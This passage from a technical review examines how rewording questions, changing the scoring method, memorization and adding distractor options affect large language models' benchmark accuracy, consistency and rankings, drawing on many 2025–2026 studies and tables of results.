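The same thing happens when models answer without options to choose from. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, for free answers to factual and mathematical questions. They screened their rewordings with two automatic checks, and in a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% asked exactly the same thing. Accuracy typically fell by 0 to 5 points, while the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,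 GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording and 89.7% averaged over all wordings. Its most common answer to each question was right 93.6% of the time, so most of the new errors affected only a minority of a question's wordings.

The largest falls for individual models come from weak evidence. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 100 reworded MMLU questions and found that accuracy fell by 5.1 points on average. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost more than 13 points, while GPT-4o gained 8.9. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original wording, which is close to chance and probably reflects a fault in how the researchers collected its answers. GPT-4o also wrote the rewordings, so it may have gained only because models answer questions more accurately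 in their own phrasing.

### Older benchmarks

Lunardi and colleagues suspected that models had seen the older benchmarks during training and so did better on the original wording. If so, more models should score above their reworded range on older benchmarks than on newer ones. The correlation between a benchmark's release date and the number of such models was −0.33, which has the expected sign but isn't statistically significant. With only six benchmarks, it would have to reach about ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

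A benchmark's age may also be a poor guide to how much of it a model has seen in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports on four base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA's test questions word for word with their answers, while the other three reproduced none. The four models reproduced from less than 0.1% to 6.9% of MMLU, and none of HellaSwag, which is a year older than MMLU. Memorization evidently depends on the developer's training data as well as the benchmark's age.

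### Do rankings survive?

A benchmark can still put models in the right order even if every score falls. Lunardi and colleagues checked this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that changed order. Between the original and median reworded scores, τ was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at most about one pair in twenty changed order.

This is a less demanding test than it seems, because the 34 models' average accuracy ranges from 24% to 87%, and no plausible rewording would make the worst of them overtake the best. The differences that matter to someone choosing a model are far smaller. The top four on MMLU scored 81%, 80%, 80% and 80%. Those four account for six of the 561 pairs of models, so completely reversing their order would lower τ by only about 0.02. The Udine result therefore supports using one wording to separate strong models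 from weak ones, but it doesn't show that one wording can rank the top models.

Rankings were less stable in tests of closely matched models. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, rewording each theorem in up to eight ways. Some rewordings reversed a comparison, for example by changing "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 16.7% of these and GPT-4o on none. When the rewording replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o was wrong 10.0% of the time and Sonnet 6.0%. The groups are small (one has only 24 statements), so the exact percentages matter less than the change in order. An evaluator who includes more rewordings of one kind than the other will favor one of the two models.

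A few faulty rewordings can also change a ranking. Thomas and Thomas examined MathCheck, a benchmark of reworded mathematics problems, and found mistakes in 4 of its 129 groups of questions. After they removed the faulty rewordings, GPT-4o fell from second to fourth among the four models compared, behind Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Only GPT-4o had given the answers marked correct on the faulty rewordings.

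*Brittlebench* tests a broader set of meaning-preserving changes and finds that they can substantially alter the ranking of models. According to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026), its results show that performance fell by up to 12% for frontier models and that rankings changed in most comparisons. These figures are probably higher than they would be for reworded question stems alone, because *Brittlebench* also changes the prompt.

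### Consistency, accuracy and model size

Lunardi and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on each benchmark against its consistency, and the points formed a U. Consistency fell as accuracy rose among models with up to 15 billion parameters (correlation −0.51), but rose with accuracy among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters (correlation 0.79).

The researchers suggest that the weakest models repeat the same answer because they barely register the meaning of the question, but add that this does not explain why the models that change their answers least are also the most often wrong. A simpler explanation is that six models seem to pick a fixed answer position. All six are in the smaller group, and they would account for the top left of the U, with 36 of its points. Small models that do respond to the question score higher, but they often only slightly favor one answer over another,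 so a new wording can change their choice. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that learning more makes a small model less stable.

The rise in consistency on the right of the U is partly arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right can't often give inconsistent answers. For that reason, some researchers look only at questions a model has already answered correctly.

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas took the 43 theorems that all nine models accepted in the original wording and measured the share that each model rejected in at least one rewording. DeepSeek V3 rejected 4.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 41.9%. These rejections were mostly repeatable. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each statement, Haiku answered at least one rewording wrong three-quarters of the time or more on 35.4% of the theorems it knew. The other models ranged from 4% to about 18%,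 and their confidence intervals overlap too much to rank them.

### Testing on questions that already cause trouble

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing how models cope with rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded about 31,600 questions from MMLU, ARC, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MathQA (mathematics problems). Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both rewordings of each question with the options in eight different orders, giving 24 answers per question. Choi kept only the questions where the model was right in all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings. This left 10,274 questions, about a third of the total.

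Choi's figures for the questions before filtering therefore describe ordinary benchmarks better than the error rates on RoParQ do, and they show much smaller effects. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.5% with the original wording, 77.0% with Gemini's and 79.2% with Claude's. On mathematics it scored 59.7%, 53.8% and 58.2%. The scores differed about as much between the two rewordings as between the original and reworded questions.

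To score consistency, Choi computed a model's accuracy on each of a question's three wordings over the eight option orders, then took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation over all questions. Higher scores mean more consistency, and each additional point means the average deviation is half as large.

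| Model | Accuracy, general knowledge | XParaCon | Accuracy, mathematics | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 2.186 | 73.8% | 1.924 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.9% | 3.219 | 86.3% | 3.114 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88.2% | 3.272 | 93.4% | 3.762 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 2.663 | 34.4% | 2.728 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% | 2.848 | 94.2% | 4.489 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 3.378 | 91.5% | 4.405 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.1% | 3.339 | 94.1% | 4.195 |
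| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 3.428 | 95.9% | 5.164 |

On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's XParaCon of 2.186 means that its accuracy on a question varied between wordings with an average standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.428 corresponds to about 9 points. Within the Llama family, consistency rises with size, as it did among the larger models in Udine. But size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-4B was more consistent on mathematics than both larger Llama models.

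Two features of the design affect the comparison. Choi selected the questions because Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent on them, so that model was bound to score badly. This may be why the less accurate Mistral-7B appears more consistent on general knowledge, and why the gap between the 8B and 70B Llama models is so large. Claude and Gemini answered rewordings they had written themselves, and Claude had the highest consistency on both sets of questions.

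Choi also tried to make three small models more consistent by training them on examples with instructions to restate the question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option was still correct before answering. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's XParaCon rose from 2.186 to 2.629 and its accuracy from 78.1% to 79.8%. In mathematics, its XParaCon rose from 1.924 to 2.316, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral-7B became more accurate but less consistent in mathematics. Only Qwen3-4B improved on both measures in both subjects, by small amounts. The trained models also received the instructions from the training examples during the test, so some of the gains may come from the prompt instead of the training.

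### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

The Udine study found little sign that reasoning before answering makes models less sensitive to a question's phrasing. When Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five chains of reasoning and take a majority vote, accuracy usually rose by less than 3% and consistency fell by about 7%. But only some of the models could follow the procedure reliably, and the result is weak evidence about later models trained specifically to reason.

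Results for reasoning models are mixed. In *FormInv*, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong on 10.0% of the theorems OpenAI's o4-mini knew, 18.4% of those DeepSeek-R1 knew, and 12.8% of those Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew when it had to answer without reasoning. About 50 theorems are too few to tell whether these differences are real. On a harder set of 100 theorems, the two reasoning models were the most consistent of the nine models, which suggests that reasoning may help more on questions that require it.

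Newer models can still lose many points when questions are reworded. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the premises of logic problems changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models by at most 1.4 points, while fully rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. These drops are probably larger than they would be on questions that test a single fact, because solving the problems requires tracking relations through a chain of statements, where one misread premise can lead to a wrong answer.

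Specialized models tested in 2026 lost much less. In *SecJev* (2026), four security models of different sizes lost between 0.07 and 0.93 points of accuracy across 1,400 pairs of original and reworded questions, and gave the same answer to both versions in 95% to 98% of the pairs. The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 95% to 89% on one task and rose from 88% to 95% on another, so the two changes nearly cancelled. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports no detectable change in accuracy for four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, although rewording changed their answers to 8% to 23% of the questions.

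There is little evidence on how rewording affects the general-purpose frontier models of 2026. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) covers GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, each with and without extended reasoning. All of them gave the same verdict on both wordings of a question at least 90% of the time, but the test had only ten pairs of yes-or-no moral questions, so a score of nine out of ten has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Sonnet was consistent on all ten pairs without reasoning and on nine with it.

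None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.1, which led MMLU-Pro in September 2026, or uses a full reworded multiple-choice benchmark on a model of its generation. In the Udine results, consistency rose with accuracy among the larger models, which suggests that models of that generation should be more consistent. But given GPT-5's 11-point loss on logic problems, rewording may still change their accuracy.

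## What causes the change: the model, the new wording or the scoring?

A model may answer a question correctly in its published wording and wrongly in a new one for any of four reasons. The model's choice may depend on the question's exact words (its surface form) as well as their meaning. The model may have memorized the published wording during training. The rewording may have changed the question's meaning or made it harder. Or the scoring method may have marked a good answer wrong. Several of these can affect the same benchmark, so researchers need to know how much of a drop in accuracy each one explains.

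| Explanation | Test that would isolate it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rewording | Have people who know the subject answer both versions, and drop rewordings whose answer changes | The fall shrinks |
| Scoring | Score the same responses by a second method | The fall shrinks |
| Memorized wording | Reword old questions and questions written after the model's training | The fall is larger on the old questions |
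| Surface form | Control for everything above and subtract the noise floor | Answers still change |

### Rewordings that change the question

The MMLU question "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23, is easy to reword in a way that changes its answer. If a paraphraser writes "How many steps of one does it take to count from 25 to 100?", the correct answer changes from 76 to 75, because there is one fewer step than there are numbers. A model that correctly picks 75 would be marked wrong under the old answer key.

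Other rewordings change the question less obviously. "How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100, counting both ends?" still has the answer 76, but it warns the model about the mistake that makes the original hard. A check that the meaning is unchanged would pass it, although the question is now easier. "How many numbers lie between 25 and 100?" has two defensible answers, 76 with both ends and 74 without. The ambiguity probably does no harm here, because 74 is not an option, but the question would be unfair if 74 were one of the wrong options.

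The largest rewording test had little protection against such faults. Lunardi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the text to reword without the options, and told it to avoid negations and complete sentence fragments. Both instructions are risky because some multiple-choice stems ask which option is not true, and others are unfinished sentences that the options complete.

The researchers leave manual checks of the rewordings to future work and offer indirect evidence that they kept the questions' meaning. Models gave more distinct answers as rewordings were added, the same happened when the order was reversed, and average accuracy was the same on the first and fifth rewordings. But the number of distinct answers can never fall as rewordings are added, and faulty rewordings would raise it too. The equal accuracies only show that the fifth rewording was no worse than the first.

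Accuracy in that test fell from about 59% to 54%. If faulty rewordings were the only cause, and models always answered them wrongly, about one rewording in twelve would have to be faulty (5/59 = 8.5%). That rate is plausible. Annotators who checked Faghih and colleagues' screened rewordings rejected 7.6% of those for GSM8K, which is more than GPT-4.1's 4.3-point fall on that benchmark.

### How researchers check rewordings

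Human review is the most direct check, but it is slow, so samples tend to be small. Janeiro and colleagues had two annotators judge 20 reworded answer options in English and 20 in Spanish. The annotators accepted 19 of the English options and all the Spanish ones. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true fault rate of up to 14%. Reviewers can also miss a change that matters only to a specialist, or only when certain distractors are present.

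A judge model can check every rewording. Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether each rewording had the same meaning as the original, and used a smaller model to test whether each question logically followed from the other. GPT-4.1-mini had also written the rewordings, so it could misread a question both when rewording it and when judging the result. The researchers repeated the GSM8K test with only the rewordings that a second judge also accepted, which raised the share of rewordings on which annotators agreed from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The table shows how often a model's most common result across all wordings (right or wrong) differed from its result on the original.

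| Model | One judge | GPT-5 as second judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 22.3% | 22.5% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on how strictly the rewordings are checked, but this holds only for the weaker models. For the four strongest in the table, between a quarter and a half of the changes disappeared under the stricter check, which suggests that faulty rewordings had caused a good part of them. However, the numbers are small (one percentage point is about ten questions), and the stricter set also had slightly fewer rewordings per question. Strict judges may also throw out valid but unusual wordings and leave only mild ones. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, the average number of rewordings per question fell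 from 8.4 to 4.4.

Using a paraphraser from a different model family than the models under test prevents a model from answering questions in its own style, but it doesn't ensure that the rewording keeps the meaning. Comparing two independent paraphrasers shows how much a result depends on who did the rewording, but both can misread an ambiguous question in the same way. Choi, who used two, also removed questions that were likely to cause trouble: those with blanks to fill in, those longer than three sentences, and those shorter than ten words, whose meaning a small change can easily alter. After this screening, the remaining questions no longer represent the whole benchmark.

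Faulty rewordings do the most damage to strict measures such as all-variants accuracy, where one fault is enough to spoil a question's result. If 5% of rewordings are faulty and the faults are independent, a question with eight rewordings has a 34% chance of containing at least one faulty rewording (1 − 0.95⁸). Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, give the same warning about an uncertainty score they base on a question's worst rewording.

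### Scoring that misses correct answers

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that the scoring causes the change. The researchers tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. Three benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the others required written answers. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers used GPT-4o to produce twelve prompt templates that differed in their instructions, option labels and the way they asked for an answer. They first scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the options, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether every model's written reply matched the correct answer.

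On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 9B scored between 25% and 90% by option probabilities, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points, so the intended figure is probably 1.7. Since 25% is chance level, the lowest score suggests that under some templates the probabilities were almost unrelated to what the model would have answered.

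Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of templates ranked the four open models, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenBookQA, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A judge model isn't always necessary. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave 0.96, the same as the judge.

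The human check in the same paper is less reassuring than the summary figures. Annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions got the same mark under every template, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Nearly half of these harder questions therefore changed between right and wrong even with human marking. The judge read written replies, while the older method never let the model write one, so the comparison changed both how the models answered and how the researchers scored them.

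Hua and colleagues varied the templates but not the questions, so their result applies only partly to the rewording studies. Lunardi and colleagues used one template with many wordings, and a badly matched template would have affected all six wordings of a question alike. Their scoring method still matters for some models. Gemma-7b-it is one of the six models that seem to have kept picking the same answer position. It is apparently also the model that scored far higher in *Look at the Text* when evaluators read its written answers, so its consistency figure probably reflects the scoring more than the model.

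### Scoring each option by its best phrasing

When an evaluator scores the full text of each option, unusual phrasing can make the correct option score lower than a wrong one. To measure this, Janeiro and colleagues at Meta trained English models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one collection of documents, and Spanish models of the same sizes on a translation of those documents. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter English model on a version of the documents translated into Spanish and back, so that mainly the wording differed.

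Models that have read the same material should score about the same. Yet the ordinary English model beat the back-translated one by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag, and the English models beat the Spanish ones by 2.7 to 3.8 points on MMLU. The researchers call these gaps false, and their method for removing them, ParaEval, has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes five alternative phrasings of every option, right and wrong. It also answers the question freely, and if that answer is correct it joins the phrasings of the correct option.
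2. A program removes duplicates and any phrasing that matches one belonging to a different option.
3. The model under test computes the log probability of every phrasing, including the original.
4. Each option gets the score of its most probable phrasing, and the option with the highest score is the model's answer.

In symbols, with a⁽ʲ⁾ᵢ as phrasing j of option i and q as the question:

answer = argmaxᵢ maxⱼ log P(a⁽ʲ⁾ᵢ | q)

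One ARC-Easy question on ecological relationships works out like this for the 1-billion-parameter English model:

| Option | Original phrasing | Best phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| predator-prey | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| mutualism | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| parasite-host (correct) | −4.2 | −0.5 ("parasitism") |
| commensalism | −4.2 | −4.2 |

Standard scoring picks mutualism, and ParaEval picks the correct option. ParaEval can also turn right answers wrong. On another question, shortening the wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" to "distance traveled" raises its score from −20.8 to −4.4, above the correct option's −7.2. Across ARC-Easy, this model gained 102 correct answers and lost 149.

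ParaEval cut the gap between the two English models from 2.3 points to 0.1 on ARC-Easy. On HellaSwag, one model's 4.4-point lead became a 1.3-point deficit. The gaps between English and Spanish on MMLU fell to about half a point. The result depends partly on which model writes the phrasings. On HellaSwag, the gap for the 8-billion-parameter models fell from 1.6 points to 0.5 with Claude's phrasings, but only to 1.4 with GPT's and 1.5 with Gemini's. On MMLU, phrasings from all three models worked.

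Larger models from other developers kept most of their gaps between English and Spanish. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's English lead fell from 7.3 points to 4.1, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 5.0 to 4.5. These models were not trained on the same material in both languages, so the remaining gaps may be real differences in knowledge.

ParaEval roughly triples the number of tokens a model has to process. On eight high-end GPUs, a test run went from 25 to 36 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 23 to 55 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one. Someone also has to generate the phrasings once per benchmark, and the method works only on models whose probabilities are available. Because it takes the best phrasing, it measures whether a model knows the answer in any form, not whether the model is consistent. It rewords the options, not the stem. Lunardi and colleagues listed the options in the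 prompt and took a number as the model's answer, so rare phrasing in an option should have mattered less in their tests.

### Labels, positions and worked examples

The layout of a multiple-choice prompt can raise a model's score even when no knowledge could help it answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) showed this in *ABCD* with NonsenseQA, a test of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also made of random words, and a randomly assigned correct answer, so accuracy should be about 25%. The researchers gave 13 open models five solved examples before each question, and put the correct option in the same position in the examples and the question. Some models then scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. With the correct options in their original random positions, all the models scored about 25%.

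This proves that models detect where the answers are, but not that they ignore real questions, because following the pattern is a sensible strategy when a question has no content. GPT-OSS-20B referred to the example answers in its written reasoning, while Qwen3-8B followed the pattern without mentioning it.

To remove these cues, Nowak and colleagues replaced the letter in front of each option with a dash and had the model write out its chosen option in full. A small model then matched the reply to the option closest in meaning. On NonsenseQA, eight of the 13 models now averaged about 25%, although GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed well above that. Writing out the answer made more difference than removing the letters. The method added about 3% to computing time.

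On real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between answer positions fell to a third on average. The reduction ranged from ninefold on CommonsenseQA to almost none on MMLU-Pro. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary tests, because the researchers rigged the examples on every benchmark except GPQA, where the variance halved. Lunardi and colleagues used no examples and never changed the order of the options, so neither can explain their results. Choi's eight option orders average out most of the effect of position.

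### Memorized wording

Lunardi and colleagues suspected memorization, though the link they found with benchmark age was not significant. Faghih and colleagues object that many answers change from wrong to right, which losing a memorized wording can't explain. Memorization therefore can't be the only cause, but it could still explain some or all of the right-to-wrong changes.

Better evidence comes from models trained before the test was published. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, appeared in 2024, after OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model can't have memorized its wording. Faghih and colleagues found that for 21.8% of the questions, the model's most common result across wordings still differed from its result on the original wording. They counted right, wrong and declined answers as three different results, so some of these changes didn't affect accuracy.

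On MMLU-Pro, many of the models that Nowak and colleagues tested scored highest when the options were in their published order. The researchers attribute this to a reliance on answer position, but memorized questions would produce the same pattern.

The direct test for memorization is to reword both old questions and questions written after the model was trained. If accuracy fell by 6 points on 1,000 old questions and by 4 points on 1,000 new ones, the 2-point difference would be the estimate of how much memorization contributes. But if each fall had a standard error of 1 point, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points (√(1² + 1²)), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 2,000 questions of each kind, and the two sets would have to be equally sensitive to rewording apart from the effect of memorization.

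### Dependence on surface form

Janeiro and colleagues' back-translated model is the most direct evidence that wording itself matters, because the researchers controlled what the model had read. It learned the same content in different words and gave different answers to the same questions. Memorization could explain part of the difference if the training documents included test questions, since back-translation would have reworded those too.

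*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* examines how small prompt changes affect the internal computation of 50 open models. It splits the score that a model gives an output into contributions from groups of input words acting together. Small changes, such as different punctuation, shifted these contributions sharply even when the output stayed the same. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, in models that use all their parameters for every token, and when the prompt included examples. The method doesn't depend on marking answers, so faulty scoring can't explain the result. But these shifts don't affect accuracy when the output stays the same, and changing punctuation is much milder than rewording a question.

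### What each design can exclude

| Study | Memorized wording | Faulty rewording | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | Not excluded: they reworded only published questions | Not excluded: the checks were indirect | Partly: the scoring was the same for every wording, but read a single token |
| Choi | Not excluded, for the same reason | Partly: screened questions and two paraphrasers | Partly: eight option orders |
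| Faghih and colleagues | Excluded for models older than the test | Mostly excluded for weaker models, less so for strong ones | Mostly excluded: free answers, with several judge models marking the factual ones |
| Hua and colleagues | Excluded: the questions never changed | Excluded, for the same reason | The cause they identify |
| Janeiro and colleagues | Partly: training was controlled | Partly: a check of 20 items per language | The cause they identify |
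| Nowak and colleagues | Excluded on NonsenseQA | Excluded: they reworded nothing | The cause they identify, along with layout |

The studies that best isolate the effect of scoring did not reword the question stems, and the largest study that did reword them can't separate the effect of wording from memorization or faulty rewordings. Faghih and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of wording, but they used free answers instead of multiple choice. None of the six studies combines old and new questions, rewordings that subject experts have answered, two scoring methods applied to the same responses, and repeated runs to measure how much results vary when nothing is changed.

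## How far does accuracy fall as wrong options are added?

Adding wrong options should lower accuracy a little even when nothing is wrong with the model or the test, because a guesser is less likely to be right. By contrast, a good rewording should leave accuracy unchanged, so any fall needs an explanation. To judge whether a fall from added options is large, an evaluator needs to know how much of a fall to expect from the lower chance of guessing correctly.

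### What arithmetic predicts

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With K options, its accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k)/K

If a model can answer 60% of the questions (k = 60%) and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 70% with four options, 64% with ten and 60.4% with 100. Adding wrong options makes lucky guesses rarer, but accuracy always stays above 60%.

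Now suppose that the model is never certain and every distractor attracts it equally. If the correct option is s times as attractive as a distractor, and the model picks options in proportion to their attractiveness, then

A = s/(s + K − 1)

With s = 7, accuracy is 7/10 with four options, 7/16 with ten and 7/106 with 100.

| Options | Only guesses lost | Equal competition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 70% |
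| 10 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 60% | 7% |

The two models are indistinguishable on a four-option test. Most of the results below fall between the two curves, so lost guesses alone can't explain them. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% with four options to 55% with ten, it has lost more than its lucky guesses, because 55% is below the 60% it was assumed to know. The longer list led it away from answers it would otherwise have picked, possibly because of a tempting distractor, a preference for certain positions, the length of the prompt, or an added option that is also correct. An evaluator can't identify the cause from the size of the fall.

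Results can also fall outside the two curves. Accuracy may not drop at all if the new options are easy to dismiss, as Eltahir and colleagues found when they filled their answer pools with unrelated options. It can also drop faster than equal competition predicts if a few distractors are much more tempting than the others. For example, a test might draw its distractors at random from 375 items, one of which the model always prefers to the right answer. If the model otherwise answers correctly, that item appears in 0.8% of four-option questions and 26% of 100-option questions, so accuracy falls from 99% to 74%, compared with the 79% that equal competition would predict.

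Researchers in pattern recognition had the same problem predicting how a system tested on a few faces would do with many. *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016) explains that accuracy on a small set puts no useful limit on accuracy with a larger one, because the original faces could be easy to tell apart and the new ones almost identical, or the reverse. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) gives a method for extrapolating when the small set is representative of the large one. Benchmarks rarely meet that condition, because different people or programs usually write the added wrong options.

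### Correcting for chance

Chance-normalised accuracy removes the part of the fall that comes from lost guesses:

NA = (A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest has a chance-normalised accuracy of .60 however many options there are. With four options it is (.70 − .25)/.75, and with 100 it is (.604 − .01)/.99. Under equal competition with s = 7, chance-normalised accuracy falls from .60 with four options to .375 with ten and .057 with 100. If chance-normalised accuracy stays flat as options are added, fewer lucky guesses are enough to explain the fall in raw accuracy.

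Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, turned this into a single number, the Bubble Index:

BI = 1 − NA(100 options) / NA(4 options)

The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The index is 0 if a model loses only its lucky guesses, and about .91 in the equal-competition example. The name comes from the idea that four-option scores contain a "competence bubble" that bursts on a longer list. But the index only shows that accuracy fell by more than the loss of lucky guesses explains, and the cause may be the distractors as much as the model.

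### One hundred Korean sentences

Lee and Son applied the index to a Korean spelling test from April 2026. The model gets a numbered list of sentences and must give the number of the one with a spelling or spacing error. They made 30 sentences with errors and kept them fixed throughout. The distractors were correct sentences from a pool of 750 based on material from the National Institute of Korean Language. To be sure of the labels, they kept a sentence only if three Korean spell checkers agreed on it.

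Each list had 4, 10, 20, 50 or 100 sentences. For every list length, the researchers ran 1,000 trials per error, with newly drawn distractors and a new order each time. They did this in an easy setting, with distractors from the simpler half of the pool, and in a harder setting, with distractors from the whole pool. The table shows results for the harder setting and the accuracy each curve predicts from the model's four-option accuracy.

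| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Only guesses lost | Equal competition | Bubble Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 98.4% | 71.6% | .13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 96.4% | 52.2% | .26 |
| A.X-4.0 (SK Telecom) | 89.0% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 19.7% | .34 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think (Naver) | 92.6% | 21.2% | 90.2% | 27.4% | .77 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B (LG) | 81.2% | 14.0% | 75.2% | 11.6% | .82 |

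The drop in lucky guesses explains less than half a point of Gemini 3 Pro's 13-point fall in accuracy and about 6 points of EXAONE's 67-point fall. HyperCLOVAX-Think scored higher than A.X-4.0 with four options, but less than half as high with 100. EXAONE's accuracy was close to the equal-competition curve, and HyperCLOVAX-Think's was below it.

The order of the options explains part of these two large drops in accuracy. With 100 sentences to choose from, HyperCLOVAX-Think picked one of the first 20 about 70% of the time and EXAONE about 60%, compared with about 14% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two weaker models seem to have picked sentences near the top of the list when they couldn't find the error.

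The three stronger models did better than equal competition predicts, partly because of averaging. If a model always spots some errors and seldom spots others, its accuracy on the easy errors barely falls as the list grows, which keeps the average up.

The choice of distractors greatly affected the results. In the easy setting, with the same 30 errors, EXAONE scored 99.8% with four options and 71.4% with 100, for a Bubble Index of .29 instead of .82. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.0% with 100 options. A Bubble Index therefore depends on the pool of distractors as well as the model, so comparing indices from different tests would be misleading.

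The results are less precise than 30,000 answers per model at each list length would suggest, because those answers come from only 30 errors. Gemini 3 Pro's chance-normalised accuracy with 100 options has a 95% interval of .83 to .88 if only the trials vary, and of .77 to .94 if the errors vary too. Lee and Son report its raw accuracy as 82.7% in another table, without explaining the difference from 85.7%.

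A list of 100 sentences also makes a longer prompt. To test whether length alone caused the fall, Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant text, such as an encyclopedia passage on astronomy. The padding made even four-option prompts about as long as unpadded prompts with 100 options. With 100 options, the accuracy of the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 varied by less than 14 points across the kinds of padding. They conclude that comparing many similar candidates is the main difficulty. HyperCLOVAX-Think was an exception, as adding English text lowered its accuracy by up to 48 points in the easy setting.

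The task is narrow and probably exaggerates the effect, because each added option is another sentence to proofread and another chance of a false alarm. On an ordinary question, a model can often work out the answer first and then look for it in the list. Lee and Son leave open whether the same pattern holds for questions that test knowledge or reasoning.

### From 5 to 160 options

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of tasks, including choosing the passage that answers a question (HotpotQA) and choosing a diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC). Its lists ran from 5 to 160 options, and accuracy fell on every task. The table compares the shortest and longest lists. The HotpotQA figures come from 1,000 questions.

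| Model and task | 5 options | 160 options | Only guesses lost | Equal competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, HotpotQA | 99.3% | 91.2% | 99.1% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 95.3% | 62.2% | 94.2% | 33.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 88.0% | 28.7% | 85.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4, MIMIC | 98.5% | 77.5% | 98.1% | 62.3% |

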